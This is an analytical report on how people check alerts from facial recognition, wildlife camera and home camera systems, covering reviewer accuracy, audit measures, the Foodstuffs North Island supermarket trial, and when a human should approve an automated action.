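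In practice, combining several people's judgments improves accuracy modestly. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) gave 113 people the same face-matching test three times. Individuals scored 81.8% in the first round. Averaging two people's ratings raised this to 84.9%, and averaging three people's raised it to 88.5%. Most of the improvement was on pairs that showed the same person. On pairs that showed different people, as in a false alert, three people together scored 81.7%, against 78.7% for one. Participants had become more willing to answer "same" in the later rounds, which probably lowered the three-person score on these pairs.

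The best evidence on hiding the first answer comes from breast screening. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed the mammograms of 1.1 million women in England, each read by two specialists, in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. Among women at their first screening, when the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the first opinion and 69.8% if they could not. Disagreements were therefore about a sixth less common when the second reader could see the first opinion. If camera reviewers went along with the first answer at that rate, about 2.4% of false alerts would get through instead of 1%.

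That loss is much smaller than those in the worst rows of the table, but these readers each examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. A newly hired guard may be far more inclined to agree with a supervisor. The study also compared clinics that differed in other ways, so hiding the answer may not explain the whole gap.

Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second takes almost no work. The English breast screening software shows the word "Entered" in place of the first opinion, so the second reader knows only that it exists. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that British systems let the second reader reveal the first opinion. A camera system should prevent this until both answers are in.

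A shop with a single guard could ask that guard to repeat the check later, though asking a colleague at another branch would help more. In Carragher and Hancock's experiment, averaging one person's three attempts raised accuracy from 81.8% to 84.0%, and leaving a week between attempts brought no clear extra benefit.

When a miss is worse than a false alarm, as in a search of footage for a gun, the operator can let either of two reviewers raise the alarm. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, across 99,013 mammograms, a second reader who didn't see the first reader's result found 82 more cancers but also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer.

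### Choosing and training reviewers

Experience is a poor guide to who is good at comparing faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, sent student volunteers to the desks of 30 passport officers in Sydney, some with a photograph of somebody else. The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones. Officers who had done the job for decades did no better than recent recruits. Nearly all had taken a short course in comparing faces part by part, but they were no more accurate than untrained people.

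One likely reason is that passport officers rarely find out whether they were right. Guards and police officers who check alerts are often in the same position. Training that tells people after each pair whether they were correct shows some promise, though White and colleagues describe the gains as modest. Carragher and Hancock report that courses lasting hours or days improve accuracy by about 6% at best, and that some don't improve it at all.

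Choosing people by ability helps more. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared students with professional forensic examiners and with super-recognisers, people with an unusual natural talent for recognising faces.

| | Students | Forensic examiners | Super-recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two pictures match | 82% | 90% | 97% |
| Checking a list of the software's candidates | 46% | 69% | 76% |

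Only seven super-recognisers took part, so their lead over the examiners could be chance. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole range of a seven-point scale, while super-recognisers mostly gave very confident answers. An operator who sends doubtful cases to another person may therefore find an examiner's "not sure" more useful.

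Tests are an imperfect way to find the best reviewers. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* reports that selecting people by their scores on standard tests brought surprisingly modest gains on a realistic task, and that combining several people's answers added more. A test should resemble the work. For example, the tests in *Selecting police super-recognisers* use photographs taken years apart and lookalikes picked out by face recognition software.

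Few shops can recruit a super-recogniser, but an owner can test the existing staff and give the alerts to whoever does best. In a test with 40 face pairs, luck can move a score by about 12 percentage points either way, so the test can identify someone who is close to guessing but can't show which of two fairly good guards is better.

Ability also matters when an operator averages human and software ratings. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, found that averaging helps when the partners are about equally accurate. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.947. People who scored as low as about 0.855 could still improve its results, but most people below that made them worse. An operator should test reviewers before averaging their ratings with the software's.

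Selecting talented reviewers is easier when few cases need a person. In a talk described in Biometric Update's *Hire the right people to be in the facial recognition loop*, White said that only 2% to 2.5% of checks in a recent test fell in the uncertain range where human judgement improves accuracy. A handful of talented people might be enough to review those.

### Planting test cases

Airport security staff almost never see a real bomb, so many airports show them fake ones. The X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the system reveals whether the threat was fake. Screeners see threats more often this way and get regular feedback, and the airport can measure each screener's hit rate, the share of fake threats they catch. EU rules require a minimum hit rate, and at many airports anyone who falls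 below it must retrain and pass a test before screening bags again.

The method works only if screeners can't tell fake threats from real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images from their own airport, where the average hit rate was 88%. About a third of the images looked wrong, such as those with a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no attacker would hide it. These flaws affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes could score highly and still miss real weapons.

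For someone who reviews face matches, the planted case should be a false match. The best source is the system's own past mistakes, because some software produces false matches that are harder to spot. In Edakoth's experiment, reviewers confirmed nearly twice as many false matches from some products as from others that were about equally accurate. The operator should plant some correct matches too, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

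A planted alert must also never reach anyone who might act on it, so the software should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer answers, before any alert goes to a guard. Each planted alert takes as long to check as a real one, and an operator needs many of them to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 50, the true rate could be from about 67% to 89%.

None of this measures how often the camera misses people. To measure that, the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) tells British forces to put volunteers, such as police officers or staff, on a "Blue Watchlist" and have them walk past the camera. The force divides the number of alerts by the number of times the volunteers passed to get the system's recall. The guidance warns against pushing recall too high, because there may be too many false alerts to manage.

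Volunteers can test the later steps as well. If the camera picks up 89% of them and the reviewer confirms 90% of those alerts, the whole system finds only about 80% of the volunteers. It will probably find a smaller share of real suspects, since the police may have only an old photograph of them and suspects have a reason to look away.

### Who decides, and who gets the message?

Careful review achieves little if other people act before it is finished or never hear the result. The evidence for this comes from incidents and official guidance, not experiments.

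On every shift, one named person should have the final say on an alert, with a deputy for breaks. In the College of Policing's guidance, that person is the engagement officer. Relying on one person creates a bottleneck, so staff need a rule for when nobody answers. If the alert is for a barred shopper, they could do nothing. If it is for a possible gun, they might call the police after 60 seconds and tell them that nobody has checked the picture.

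Other people should normally hear about an alert only after the decider has confirmed it. This delays a genuine warning, but at Kenwood the delay would have been about two minutes. If an operator has to warn people at once, the message should link to a live page instead of containing the picture, so that anyone who opens the link after a cancellation sees "cancelled" across the image. The system can prompt every recipient to acknowledge the cancellation, and somebody can phone those who don't.

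People can bypass all of these safeguards with a screenshot or a phone call. A police dispatcher who receives a report based on a camera alert should therefore ring the decider while officers are on their way. This requires occasional practice and a phone number that someone always answers.

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the system without extra work or fear of punishment. In Catalonia, officials use software called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. According to Agudo and colleagues, an official who changes a rating needs another person to validate the change. This may prevent careless changes, but it makes agreeing easier. On a camera system, confirming and rejecting an alert should take the same number of clicks and require the same short note. Managers should judge reviewers on their record with planted cases, and not punish them for rejecting one alert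 that turned out to be right. The operator has to accept that reviewers will miss some real cases.

### What to record, and how to read it

An operator can tell whether the check works only by keeping records, and each measure has a weakness.

| Measure | Worrying result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | The reviewer confirms many false matches | Rejecting everything gives a perfect score |
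| Override rate (share of alerts rejected) | Far below the share known to be false | Rejecting at random raises it |
| Review time | Most confirmations take a second or two | A slow check isn't necessarily a good one |
| Changes of mind | The reviewer nearly always switches to the software's answer | Switching is sensible if the software is usually right |
| Outcome of each action | Staff often approach the wrong person | It leaves out correct alerts that the reviewer rejected |

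Review time is a poor measure of accuracy. In a test with photographs, passport officers in Sydney took much longer than students but were hardly more accurate. Review times are more useful for finding people who decided too quickly to have looked at all. Catch rates at the start and end of a shift are also worth comparing, because people get worse at spotting mismatched faces during a long session.

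A system can detect that a reviewer changed their mind only if it stores their first answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures how often people switch to the AI's answer and how often they end up right after initially disagreeing with it. The second measure is more informative because it distinguishes reviewers who switch when they should from those who always switch.

Overall accuracy can hide a change in the kind of mistake people make. In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that showing a recommendation lowered how much evidence people required without changing their scores. Experts were as susceptible as novices. An operator should therefore count wrongful confirmations and wrongful rejections separately.

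To interpret the override rate, the operator needs to know how many alerts are false, which an audit of a random sample can estimate. If 5% are false, a reviewer who catches 80% of those will reject at least 4% of all alerts. The chance that such a reviewer rejects none of 100 alerts is 0.96^100, or about 1.7%, so someone who has confirmed 100 in a row is probably not checking or can't tell the faces apart. For 20 alerts the chance is 44%, so confirming all 20 is little evidence of either problem.

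Users of RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, disagree with its ratings 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. This suggests that users disagree too rarely, but doesn't prove it, because the 3.2% covers all ratings, not just the high ones, and a prisoner can be a real risk and still not reoffend.

When the software is very accurate, the override rate is almost useless for judging whether reviewers are checking its alerts. About one in 200 of the Metropolitan Police's alerts is false, so an officer who catches 80% of false alerts still has a 45% chance of rejecting none in 200 alerts. An officer who confirms every alert without looking would also reject none, so telling the two apart would require planted test cases.

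## How do shops, wildlife projects and homes run their systems?

Planting test cases and tracking override rates would be difficult for a supermarket, a ranger post or a household, and their arrangements are usually simpler. A few are well documented. A New Zealand supermarket group has published its procedure for facial recognition, and conservation researchers have published designs, costs and error rates for cameras that detect elephants and tigers. There is little evidence about home cameras beyond owners' stories of what went wrong.

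### A trial in 25 supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island franchises more than 300 shops, including the New World and PAK'nSAVE supermarkets. Between 8 February and 7 September 2024, 25 of them used live facial recognition to look for people whom staff had put on a watchlist for violence, threats or serious theft. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the national privacy regulator, the system made 225,972,004 face scans and raised 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches.

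Many of the scans are repeats of the same people, so they don't show how many shoppers passed the cameras. The average store had about 70 alerts in seven months, or one every three days. If two members of staff each spent two minutes on every alert, the checks would have taken the average store less than five hours. A second reviewer costs a shop like this almost nothing in wages, as long as two trained people are on duty when an alert arrives. But because the alerts are so few and spread over many shifts, each member of staff gets little practice at checking them.

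These reviewers also had more errors to catch than London's police do. Staff did not confirm 534 alerts (31%), whereas about 0.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were false. Staff may have rejected some correct matches and confirmed some wrong ones, so 69% is only a rough estimate of the system's precision.

### How many people did staff wrongly approach?

Foodstuffs North Island first reported one misidentification and four cases in which staff established a customer's identity after speaking to them. In *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*, an article for the consumer group Consumer NZ, O'Shea (2024) counted all five as mistakes. Staff had approached only about half of the people flagged, so O'Shea put the error rate at one in 175 approaches, compared with the one in 1,750 alerts that the company's figures suggested.

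Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) summarises the final evaluation by Scarlatti, an analytics firm that the group paid. The number of people whom staff had wrongly approached had risen to nine, about one in every 100 approaches, and staff had asked two of them to leave. In the same release, the group's lawyer said it had "gotten it right over 98% of the time". That can't be the share of alerts that were correct, since only 69% were confirmed matches. It seems to include every alert that didn't lead to a known mistake, even if nobody approached the customer.

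Scarlatti attributed all nine cases to a failure in the human process. This is partly fair, because the rules required two trained people to confirm a match before anyone acted. But the software had also made mistakes, by producing false matches that staff then failed to reject. According to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025), Foodstuffs raised the match threshold from 90% to 92.5% during the trial after false matches had harmed two people.

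The number could also be higher than nine, because staff kept poor notes. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest article for a civil liberties group, Sagen counted the cases in the regulator's full report where the check had failed or the notes left doubt.

| What the stores' notes showed | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Staff approached someone without two people confirming the match, or learned afterwards that they had the wrong person | up to 13 |
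| Staff approached someone, but the notes did not record the match | 31 |
| The notes were unclear about both the match and whether staff approached anyone | 73 |
| Total | up to 117 |

Sagen calls these 117 cases potential failures. They make up about 7% of alerts. That figure is an upper limit, because an employee can check a match properly without recording it. If staff had wrongly approached all 117 people, more than one in eight approaches would have been a mistake. The real rate is probably much closer to one in 100, since people wrongly accused of theft tend to complain, but the notes can't confirm it.

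No one can tell whether the mistakes fell mainly on Māori or Pacific shoppers. Foodstuffs told O'Shea that it had collected no ethnicity data, for privacy reasons. Taiuru, an expert on Māori data whom O'Shea interviewed, thought staff could have noted their own impression of a customer's ethnicity without asking.

Sagen also quotes the evaluator's view that facial recognition most likely leads staff to approach more people by mistake, because they approach more people overall. Guards who rely on memory also make mistakes, but they probably approach fewer customers.

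### What happened in Rotorua

The best-known mistake happened on 2 April 2024 at the New World Westend supermarket in Rotorua. *Supermarket facial recognition trial* (Conchie, 2024) gives the account of the customer, Te Ani Solomon, who was shopping with her teenage son. Two employees approached her in the meat section, and one told her loudly that she had been "trespassed", the New Zealand term for a formal ban, and had to leave.

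Solomon gave them three forms of identification. She saw that the picture on their phone seemed to show a Māori woman in a cap. Solomon, who is also Māori, told them the woman was somebody else, but they kept questioning her identity. After about ten minutes she left without the chops and broke down in the car park.

Foodstuffs called it "a genuine case of human error" and apologised. Its spokesperson said two trained people must verify every match and that the team "didn't err on the side of caution", but this does not show whether two people had compared the pictures. Foodstuffs' statement mentions only its own team, whereas Taiuru says in Te Ao Māori News' *Māori leaders question Bunnings' facial recognition rollout* (2026) that Solomon's photograph also went to reviewers in Australia, who made the same mistake.

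Three forms of identification may not have been conclusive. Under the group's current rules, a watchlist entry includes a name only if the person gave one or staff learned it some other way. When an entry has no name, a driving licence can't prove that a customer isn't the woman in the picture. Staff have to compare the two faces again, after they have already accused the customer and while she is standing upset in front of them.

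According to Sagen, the regulator found that Foodstuffs should have checked for poor watchlist pictures before the trial began, and listed its failure to do so as one of four causes of a serious misidentification.

### What the regulator concluded, and what the company claims

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) concluded that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. It found that scanning every visitor's face was highly intrusive, but that the safeguards reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. The finding covers only the trial, with the safeguards the stores used.

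The regulator was less sure about bias. The software came from overseas and lacked training data on New Zealand's population, so the regulator wanted human checks to reduce any remaining bias against Māori and Pacific people. Shop staff may struggle to do this. In the experiment by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues, human panels' error rates differed far more between racial groups than the software's did. Monitoring how skin tone affects both the software's accuracy and the staff's response may be more useful. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that the Commissioner, Michael Webster, asked for this.

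Foodstuffs bases its case for the system on Scarlatti's estimate that it reduced serious harm in the trial stores by 16%, or roughly 100 incidents. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives the trial figure as 115 incidents and extends the estimate to July 2026. The evaluator estimated that the system had prevented 369 serious incidents in total by then, and had reduced serious harm by 13%, shoplifting by 23% and breaches of bans by 31%.

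These estimates are hard to check. If 115 incidents were 16% of the total, the 25 stores would otherwise have had about 720 in seven months. But O'Shea notes that the group had reported only 130 cases of assault or abuse across all 320 of its North Island stores in an earlier six-month period. The evaluation also includes disorderly conduct, which may explain much of the gap, but Foodstuffs refused to give O'Shea the figures that might have settled the question.

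The comparison group was also weak. Stores without the cameras were meant to be controls, but according to Sagen they lost interest and reported less, so the evaluation relied more on how each store changed over time. Any other change during those months, such as extra staff training, could look like an effect of the cameras. The regulator still accepted that the system had reduced harmful behaviour, but advised some caution about the results.

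### The procedure since August 2026

Foodstuffs rewrote its procedure after the trial and after New Zealand's biometrics code came into force. The main rules are these:

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Adding someone to the watchlist | Two authorised employees confirm that the person qualifies and that the picture is good enough |
| Who can't be added | Anyone under 18 or with a disability |
| Time on the list | Up to two years for an offender, three months for an accomplice |
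| Alert | Only when the match score is 93% or higher |
| Confirmation | Two authorised employees must both accept the match, or nobody acts |
| Deletion | Unmatched faces within 60 seconds, matched faces at midnight the same day |
| Record | An automatic email to head office about each alert, without the picture, which the group keeps for three years |

Requiring two people to approve each watchlist entry can stop staff from listing an innocent customer, a mistake that a later check on the alert can't catch. The second person helps only if they check the evidence for the incident as well as the quality of the photograph, and the rules require both checks.

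Each store keeps its own watchlist and doesn't share it with other stores. New World Westend had banned more than 250 people at the time of the Rotorua incident. If 25 stores pooled lists of that size, each shopper's chance of a false match would be about 25 times as high, and anyone listed by mistake would be on the watchlist at every store. But because the lists are separate, a violent customer can go to another branch without setting off an alert.

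Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company, chose a central list for its trial in three Christchurch supermarkets. According to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*, its alerts include the person's name and the label "High Risk" or "Extreme Threat". Staff may need that warning before they approach someone, but reading it before they compare the faces could also make them more inclined to see a match.

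The North Island group calls its 93% threshold an "accuracy level", which could mislead staff because the figure is a similarity score, not the share of alerts that are right. In the trial, with the threshold at 90% and later 92.5%, only 69% of alerts were confirmed. The new setting should improve on that a little, but an employee who believes each alert is 93% certain to be right will probably reject too few alerts.

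The confirmation rule requires staff to find the faces "reasonably identical", a phrase two people could easily interpret differently. Nothing requires them to judge separately, so a junior colleague can go along with the duty manager. The rule also covers only the match. Staff or hired guards still have to find the right customer in the aisles, and Sainsbury's says its own staff got that step wrong.

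The emails should fix the worst problem with the trial's records, because head office now gets some record of every alert even if the store writes nothing. But the emails have no pictures, so head office can't judge from them whether the two faces matched. By the next morning the store has also deleted the camera image, which protects the customer's privacy. A store could keep that protection and still have a proper audit if a third person rechecked a few alerts each week before midnight.

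Every three months, staff also review the watchlist for entries that cause too many false alerts. This takes little effort and is well worth copying. A blurred picture can cause repeated false matches, and deleting it saves reviewers from having to catch each one.

The process for getting off the list is weaker. The customer has to email the store's name, the date and time of the incident, what happened and why the entry should be removed. Someone listed by mistake may know none of this. Customers who prove their identity can ask whether they are on a list, but staff have discretion to remove an entry only "in limited circumstances".

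Other shops have adopted similar rules. The hardware chain Bunnings began using facial recognition in two Hamilton stores in April 2026, also with a 93% threshold. It told Te Ao Māori News that two in-house employees would check each match. Their training covers respectful treatment of people with traditional Māori facial tattoos. The *Otago Daily Times* article "Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport" reports a trial in 18 shops of another chain.

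### Alerts from the forest

Wildlife researchers have long used camera traps, which take a picture when something warm moves in front of them. Someone usually collects the pictures months later, too late to stop an elephant from eating a farmer's crops. Sending every picture immediately isn't practical in a forest without phone coverage, because satellite links are slow and expensive. Newer systems therefore run the recognition model beside the camera and send only the results that matter.

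Whytock, Suijten and colleagues (2023) built an alert system for Gabon in Central Africa, described in *Real-time alerts from AI-enabled camera traps using the Iridium satellite network*. They modified an ordinary camera trap to wake a small computer in a nearby tree. The computer copies the picture over a short-range wireless link, labels it "elephant", "human" or "other", sends the label by satellite with the time and place, and switches itself off to save power. Park staff called ecoguards receive the result as a WhatsApp message.

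The parts cost about €1,185, and running the system costs €22.50 a month. Six rechargeable batteries and a small solar panel can power it for at least three months at about 17 pictures a day. In the field test, half the alerts arrived within 7.35 minutes of the picture. At a site beside a farming village, where the computer had a poor view of the sky, the typical delay was about five hours, and some alerts took days.

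The model's elephant alerts were right 82% of the time, and it recognised 86% of the elephant pictures. But 226 of the 814 test pictures (28%) produced no message. One computer sat too low under dense trees to reach the satellite, and another ran out of power because of a charging fault that the team later fixed. If the model did equally well on the lost pictures, only about 62% of elephant pictures led to a correct alert (0.72 × 0.86). A passing elephant usually triggers several pictures, so the chance of missing it altogether is lower, unless the whole unit is out of contact. A project that tests only its model would overlook these losses.

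The ecoguards also have no picture to check. They receive just the model's label, so they can only trust it, ignore it or go and look. For elephants this is tolerable, since the 18% of alerts that are wrong mainly lead to wasted trips. The label "human" is much less useful, because it covers a poacher, a farmer and a researcher changing the batteries. Whytock and colleagues suggest letting people request a picture when they need one. A heavily compressed thumbnail would cost about $2, so requesting one for each doubtful alert is affordable, while sending all 17 pictures a day would cost around $1,000 a month.

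Even four working cameras produced more messages than staff could easily follow. Whytock and colleagues therefore recommend sending one alert for each burst of pictures, with the label the model gave most often. This would also remove some errors, because a mislabelled picture could no longer trigger an alert by itself.

### Tigers, poachers and rats

TrailGuard AI, a system from the American company Nightjar, sends the picture itself over the mobile phone network. *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers* (Dertien, Negi and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 12 units in a forest corridor in central India and seven in a tiger reserve near the Nepalese border. Pictures of tigers reached officials 30 to 42 seconds after the camera detected the animal. Several of the researchers worked for organisations behind the product.

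The model saves power by filtering out unwanted pictures, because sending a picture uses far more energy than classifying it. On one charge, a unit can send about 2,300 pictures and store another 1,500 to 2,000 false triggers, such as moving leaves, without sending them. Filtering also reduces false alarms. Dertien and colleagues warn that people who often receive false alarms could learn to ignore the alerts.

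The threshold determines which animals people hear about. When the team set it very low, the tiger detector also sent pictures of leopards and sloth bears, which can be dangerous to villagers too. Officials can see the picture and easily correct a wrong label, so a low threshold does little harm beyond sending extra messages. The Gabon system would need a higher threshold because its users can't see the pictures.

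Dertien and colleagues call the tiger detector highly accurate because its median probability across 61 detections was 0.988. That number is the model's own confidence score and doesn't measure precision or recall.

Pictures made the biggest difference when the camera had detected a person. Cameras near villages sent daily pictures of people grazing cattle or gathering forest products, and an official could see that they weren't poachers. In the northern reserve, one camera photographed a group with a gun and knives, and on another date the same group with what appeared to be a poached deer. The authorities identified the people from the pictures and began an investigation. The reviewer's judgement matters as much here as in a shop, because a mistake could lead officials to accuse an innocent villager.

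The system sent detections quickly, but forest officials were slow to decide which ones were worrying and text village leaders. A warning that reaches an official in 40 seconds but a herder the next morning is too late to protect the herder's livestock. Dertien and colleagues had too few cases to tell whether the alerts reduced attacks. A project that wants to protect livestock has to decide in advance who will call the village at night, and it may do better to send the alerts to village leaders too, as the team suggests.

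New Zealand's Department of Conservation looks for rats with a similar system called Sentinel. This small computer, from the nonprofit Conservation X Labs, plugs into an existing camera trap and can send its results by phone network, satellite or radio. Dante Wasmuht, the nonprofit's head of AI, told Mongabay that about 30 units on Ulva Island, which is supposed to be free of rats, took around 100,000 pictures in six months. The units recorded 45 rat events, and staff put traps where the rats had been.

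This is a good use of a model with human follow-up. Checking all 100,000 pictures at five seconds each would take a person about 140 hours, and many people would miss something so rare. A false alert means that someone looks at a picture unnecessarily or puts a trap in the wrong place. A miss is much worse, since rats that settle and breed could force the department into a large eradication campaign, sometimes with poison dropped from the air. The threshold for an alert should therefore be low. Wasmuht's account, which comes from the maker, gives no figure for missed rats.

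### Surveys that can wait

Most wildlife surveys don't need an answer within minutes. Researchers counting the zebras in a park can have people check the model's labels over weeks or months, and ask several people about the same picture.

Huebner, Palmer and Packer (2024), in *Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications*, studied human review at Snapshot Safari, a network of camera surveys in six African countries where online volunteers identify the animals. When the Serengeti survey first went online in 2013, volunteers worked through 1.2 million observations in three days. More than 120 similar projects now compete for volunteers, so the network uses a model to reduce how many people need to see each picture.

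One model first predicts whether the picture is empty. If two volunteers agree that it is, the picture leaves the queue. If either disagrees, three more people vote and the majority decides. A second model then suggests a species for the pictures with animals. When it is at least 80% confident that an animal is a wildebeest, for example, no more votes are needed if the first five volunteers agree. Less familiar animals need more votes, and the research team examines any picture on which 15 volunteers can't reach a majority. Before the network used AI, up to 20 people looked at each picture.

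In this network, people see every picture, and the model's confidence affects only how many people see each one. Under the two-threshold rule, by contrast, confident answers skip human review. The network's approach takes far more labour, which is practical because the reviewers are unpaid.

Huebner and colleagues compared the results with experts' labels for 5,314 observations from the Serengeti. The model alone was wrong 34.9% of the time, and the combined process 8.7%.

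| Animal | Model alone | With volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 5.6% wrong | 1.3% wrong |
| Wildebeest | 7.6% wrong | 5.9% wrong |
| Thomson's gazelle | 7.2% wrong | 9.5% wrong |
| All 44 kinds of animal in the test | 34.9% wrong | 8.7% wrong |

The overall figures understate how well the model would do in everyday use, because the researchers included every available record of rare species and spread the rest evenly across the common ones. In the Serengeti training pictures, three common species made up about 65% of the total. In an earlier test with a more ordinary mix, the model was right 89.4% of the time. The volunteers therefore help much less with a typical day's pictures than the drop from 34.9% to 8.7% suggests.

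Volunteers help most with rare animals. Fifteen species had fewer than five training pictures each, and the model never recognised 11 of them. Volunteers can identify an animal they have never seen by comparing it with the field guide on their screen. But they made the results worse for Thomson's gazelle and the aardwolf, which are easily mistaken for other animals. A project could compare volunteers with the model for each species, and accept the model's answer where volunteers don't improve on it.

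Even with a confidence threshold, a project can miss rare animals. The model was at least 95% confident about 70% of the pictures in the earlier test, and 97.2% of those answers were right. If a project accepted 100,000 such answers without review, about 2,800 would be wrong. Those errors would hardly affect an estimate of the wildebeest population, but they could include every wild dog photographed that year. A survey of common animals can therefore accept confident labels without review, but a search for a rare animal needs people to check confident labels too, or at least those for the animals that the model confuses with it.

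### Home cameras that report fires and bears

Home security cameras used to send alerts that said little more than "motion detected", but several makers now use AI to describe the scene in a sentence. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* collects owners' experiences. The descriptions are often right and can include details such as the model of a truck, but they can be alarming when they are wrong.

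Kristi Buckley was at work in Houston when her Wyze camera alerted her that the neighbour's house was on fire. She hurried into a hallway to play the video, which showed the red brake lights of the neighbour's car. The camera has since repeated the same false alert, and has also misidentified a reflection in the window as a tornado. On Long Island, Tauf Chowdhury's Ring camera misidentified a fat raccoon as a bear.

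Vanessa Soderstrom's Blink camera in Florida reported someone at the sliding glass door, and she first thought it was a break-in. The camera had picked up the reflection of her niece, who was inside. It later reported a brown bear in the yard when Soderstrom was sweeping there in brown clothes. Alerts can also leave out important details. When William Dickey stood in front of one of these cameras in Maine, wearing the mask of a murderous clown from a horror film, it reported a person standing on the porch and looking around.

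The owner is the only reviewer, with no training, no colleague to ask and often no way of getting home quickly. But the check is easy, because anyone can tell brake lights from a burning house. A few seconds of video corrected mistakes that the sentence alone would not have revealed. Buckley's task was easier than that of a guard comparing two strangers' faces, or an ecoguard with only the word "elephant".

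Owners may stop checking alerts if most are false. Suppose a camera sends 20 descriptions a day and wrongly mentions fire in one of every 1,000, which comes to about seven false fire alerts a year. If a real fire happens in view of the camera once in 200 years, there will be about 1,460 false alerts for each real one. Watching a ten-second clip for each alert would take about four hours per real fire, which is very little time for the chance to save a house. Yet an owner who has seen the same brake lights 20 times will find it hard to open the next clip, and Soderstrom was already less worried by the time of the bear.

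The wording of the alerts makes this worse. "Neighbour's house on fire" doesn't tell an owner that the model might have detected only a red glow. The companies could fix that by including a still picture or writing "possible fire". Wyze and Ring both say they improve their models with customers' feedback, but neither gives an error rate in the article, so a buyer can't tell how often to expect a false fire alert.

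### Who checks, how fast and at whose expense

| System | Who checks | Time available | Cost of a false alert | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foodstuffs North Island | Two trained employees | Minutes, while the customer is in the shop | Staff accuse an innocent shopper | A violent customer goes unnoticed |
| Gabon elephant alerts | Ecoguards, without a picture | Minutes to hours | A wasted trip | Elephants eat a farmer's crops |
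| TrailGuard AI | Forest officials, with a picture | Minutes | A needless warning, or suspicion of a villager | A tiger kills livestock, or poachers get away |
| Snapshot Safari | Several volunteers, then researchers | Weeks or longer | A wrong entry in the data | A rare animal goes uncounted |
| Home camera | The owner | Seconds to minutes | A fright, or a needless emergency call | A fire or break-in goes unnoticed |

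The supermarket has the strictest check, and it needs one because a false alert harms the shopper more than the shop. A ranger who walks an hour to find no elephant has good reason to move the camera or retrain the model, and Chowdhury declined to pay for the AI once a free trial ended. But a shopper wrongly told to leave can't adjust the threshold, and in a town with few supermarkets may have nowhere else to buy groceries. Staff may not learn of the mistake unless the shopper complains.

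Some of the harm from wildlife and home cameras also falls on people who did not choose to be in the system, such as a villager photographed by a forest camera or a neighbour whose visitor an owner reports to the police as an intruder. Neither setting has a rule like the supermarket's, which requires two people to agree before anyone acts, although a forest official could easily send a colleague a picture of a suspected poacher before naming anyone.

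## At which steps should human judgement stay?

Foodstuffs' supermarkets and Gabon's ecoguards need different checks because a mistake has different consequences in each place. Four questions help an operator decide whether a step needs a person:

- Can someone undo the act?
- Whom does it harm if it is wrong?
- Is there time to check first?
- Can a person see something the model can't?

Some acts can be undone only for a limited time. A cage door that shuts in the wrong animal does little harm if it reopens within ten minutes, but may do a lot if it reopens after a day in the sun. It also matters whether the act harms the owner or, as in a shop, people who can't adjust the system. A reviewer can check records and ask questions as well as look at the picture. If they can't find out anything that the model lacks, their approval only delays the act and makes them someone to blame.

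A person should approve an action before the system takes it if the action is hard to undo, could harm somebody who didn't choose the system, and leaves time for a check that might reveal a mistake. If the action can be undone quickly, a person only needs to watch and be able to stop it. If mistakes are small and easy to correct, reviewing a sample later is enough. An "approve" button doesn't make an action safe if nobody can undo it and it either can't wait or is something a person can judge no better than the system. In those cases, the operator has to choose a milder action, test the system thoroughly beforehand, or not automate the action at all.

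### A shop's system, step by step

The table applies the four questions to a shop that uses facial recognition to keep out people it has barred.

| Step | Can someone undo it? | Whom does an error harm? | Time to check | What can a person add? | Where a person belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | With difficulty, once the shop relies on the cameras | Every visitor | Months | Whether the shop needs the system | Before |
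| Watchlist entry | Yes, if anyone notices the mistake | One customer, at every visit | Days | Evidence of what happened | Before |
| Threshold | Yes, in minutes | Every visitor | Days | Which mistakes are worse | Before, then watching |
| Single alert | Yes, until staff act on it | Nobody yet | Seconds to minutes | Sometimes, a difference between the faces | Before action, if many alerts are wrong |
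| Action | Not fully | The customer | Seconds to minutes | Behaviour, records, the customer's answer | Before |
| Appeal | Yes, but the ban continues meanwhile | The customer | Days | The customer's account | Before any refusal |
| Audit | Not after the shop deletes the data | Future visitors | Weeks | Patterns of mistakes | Afterwards |

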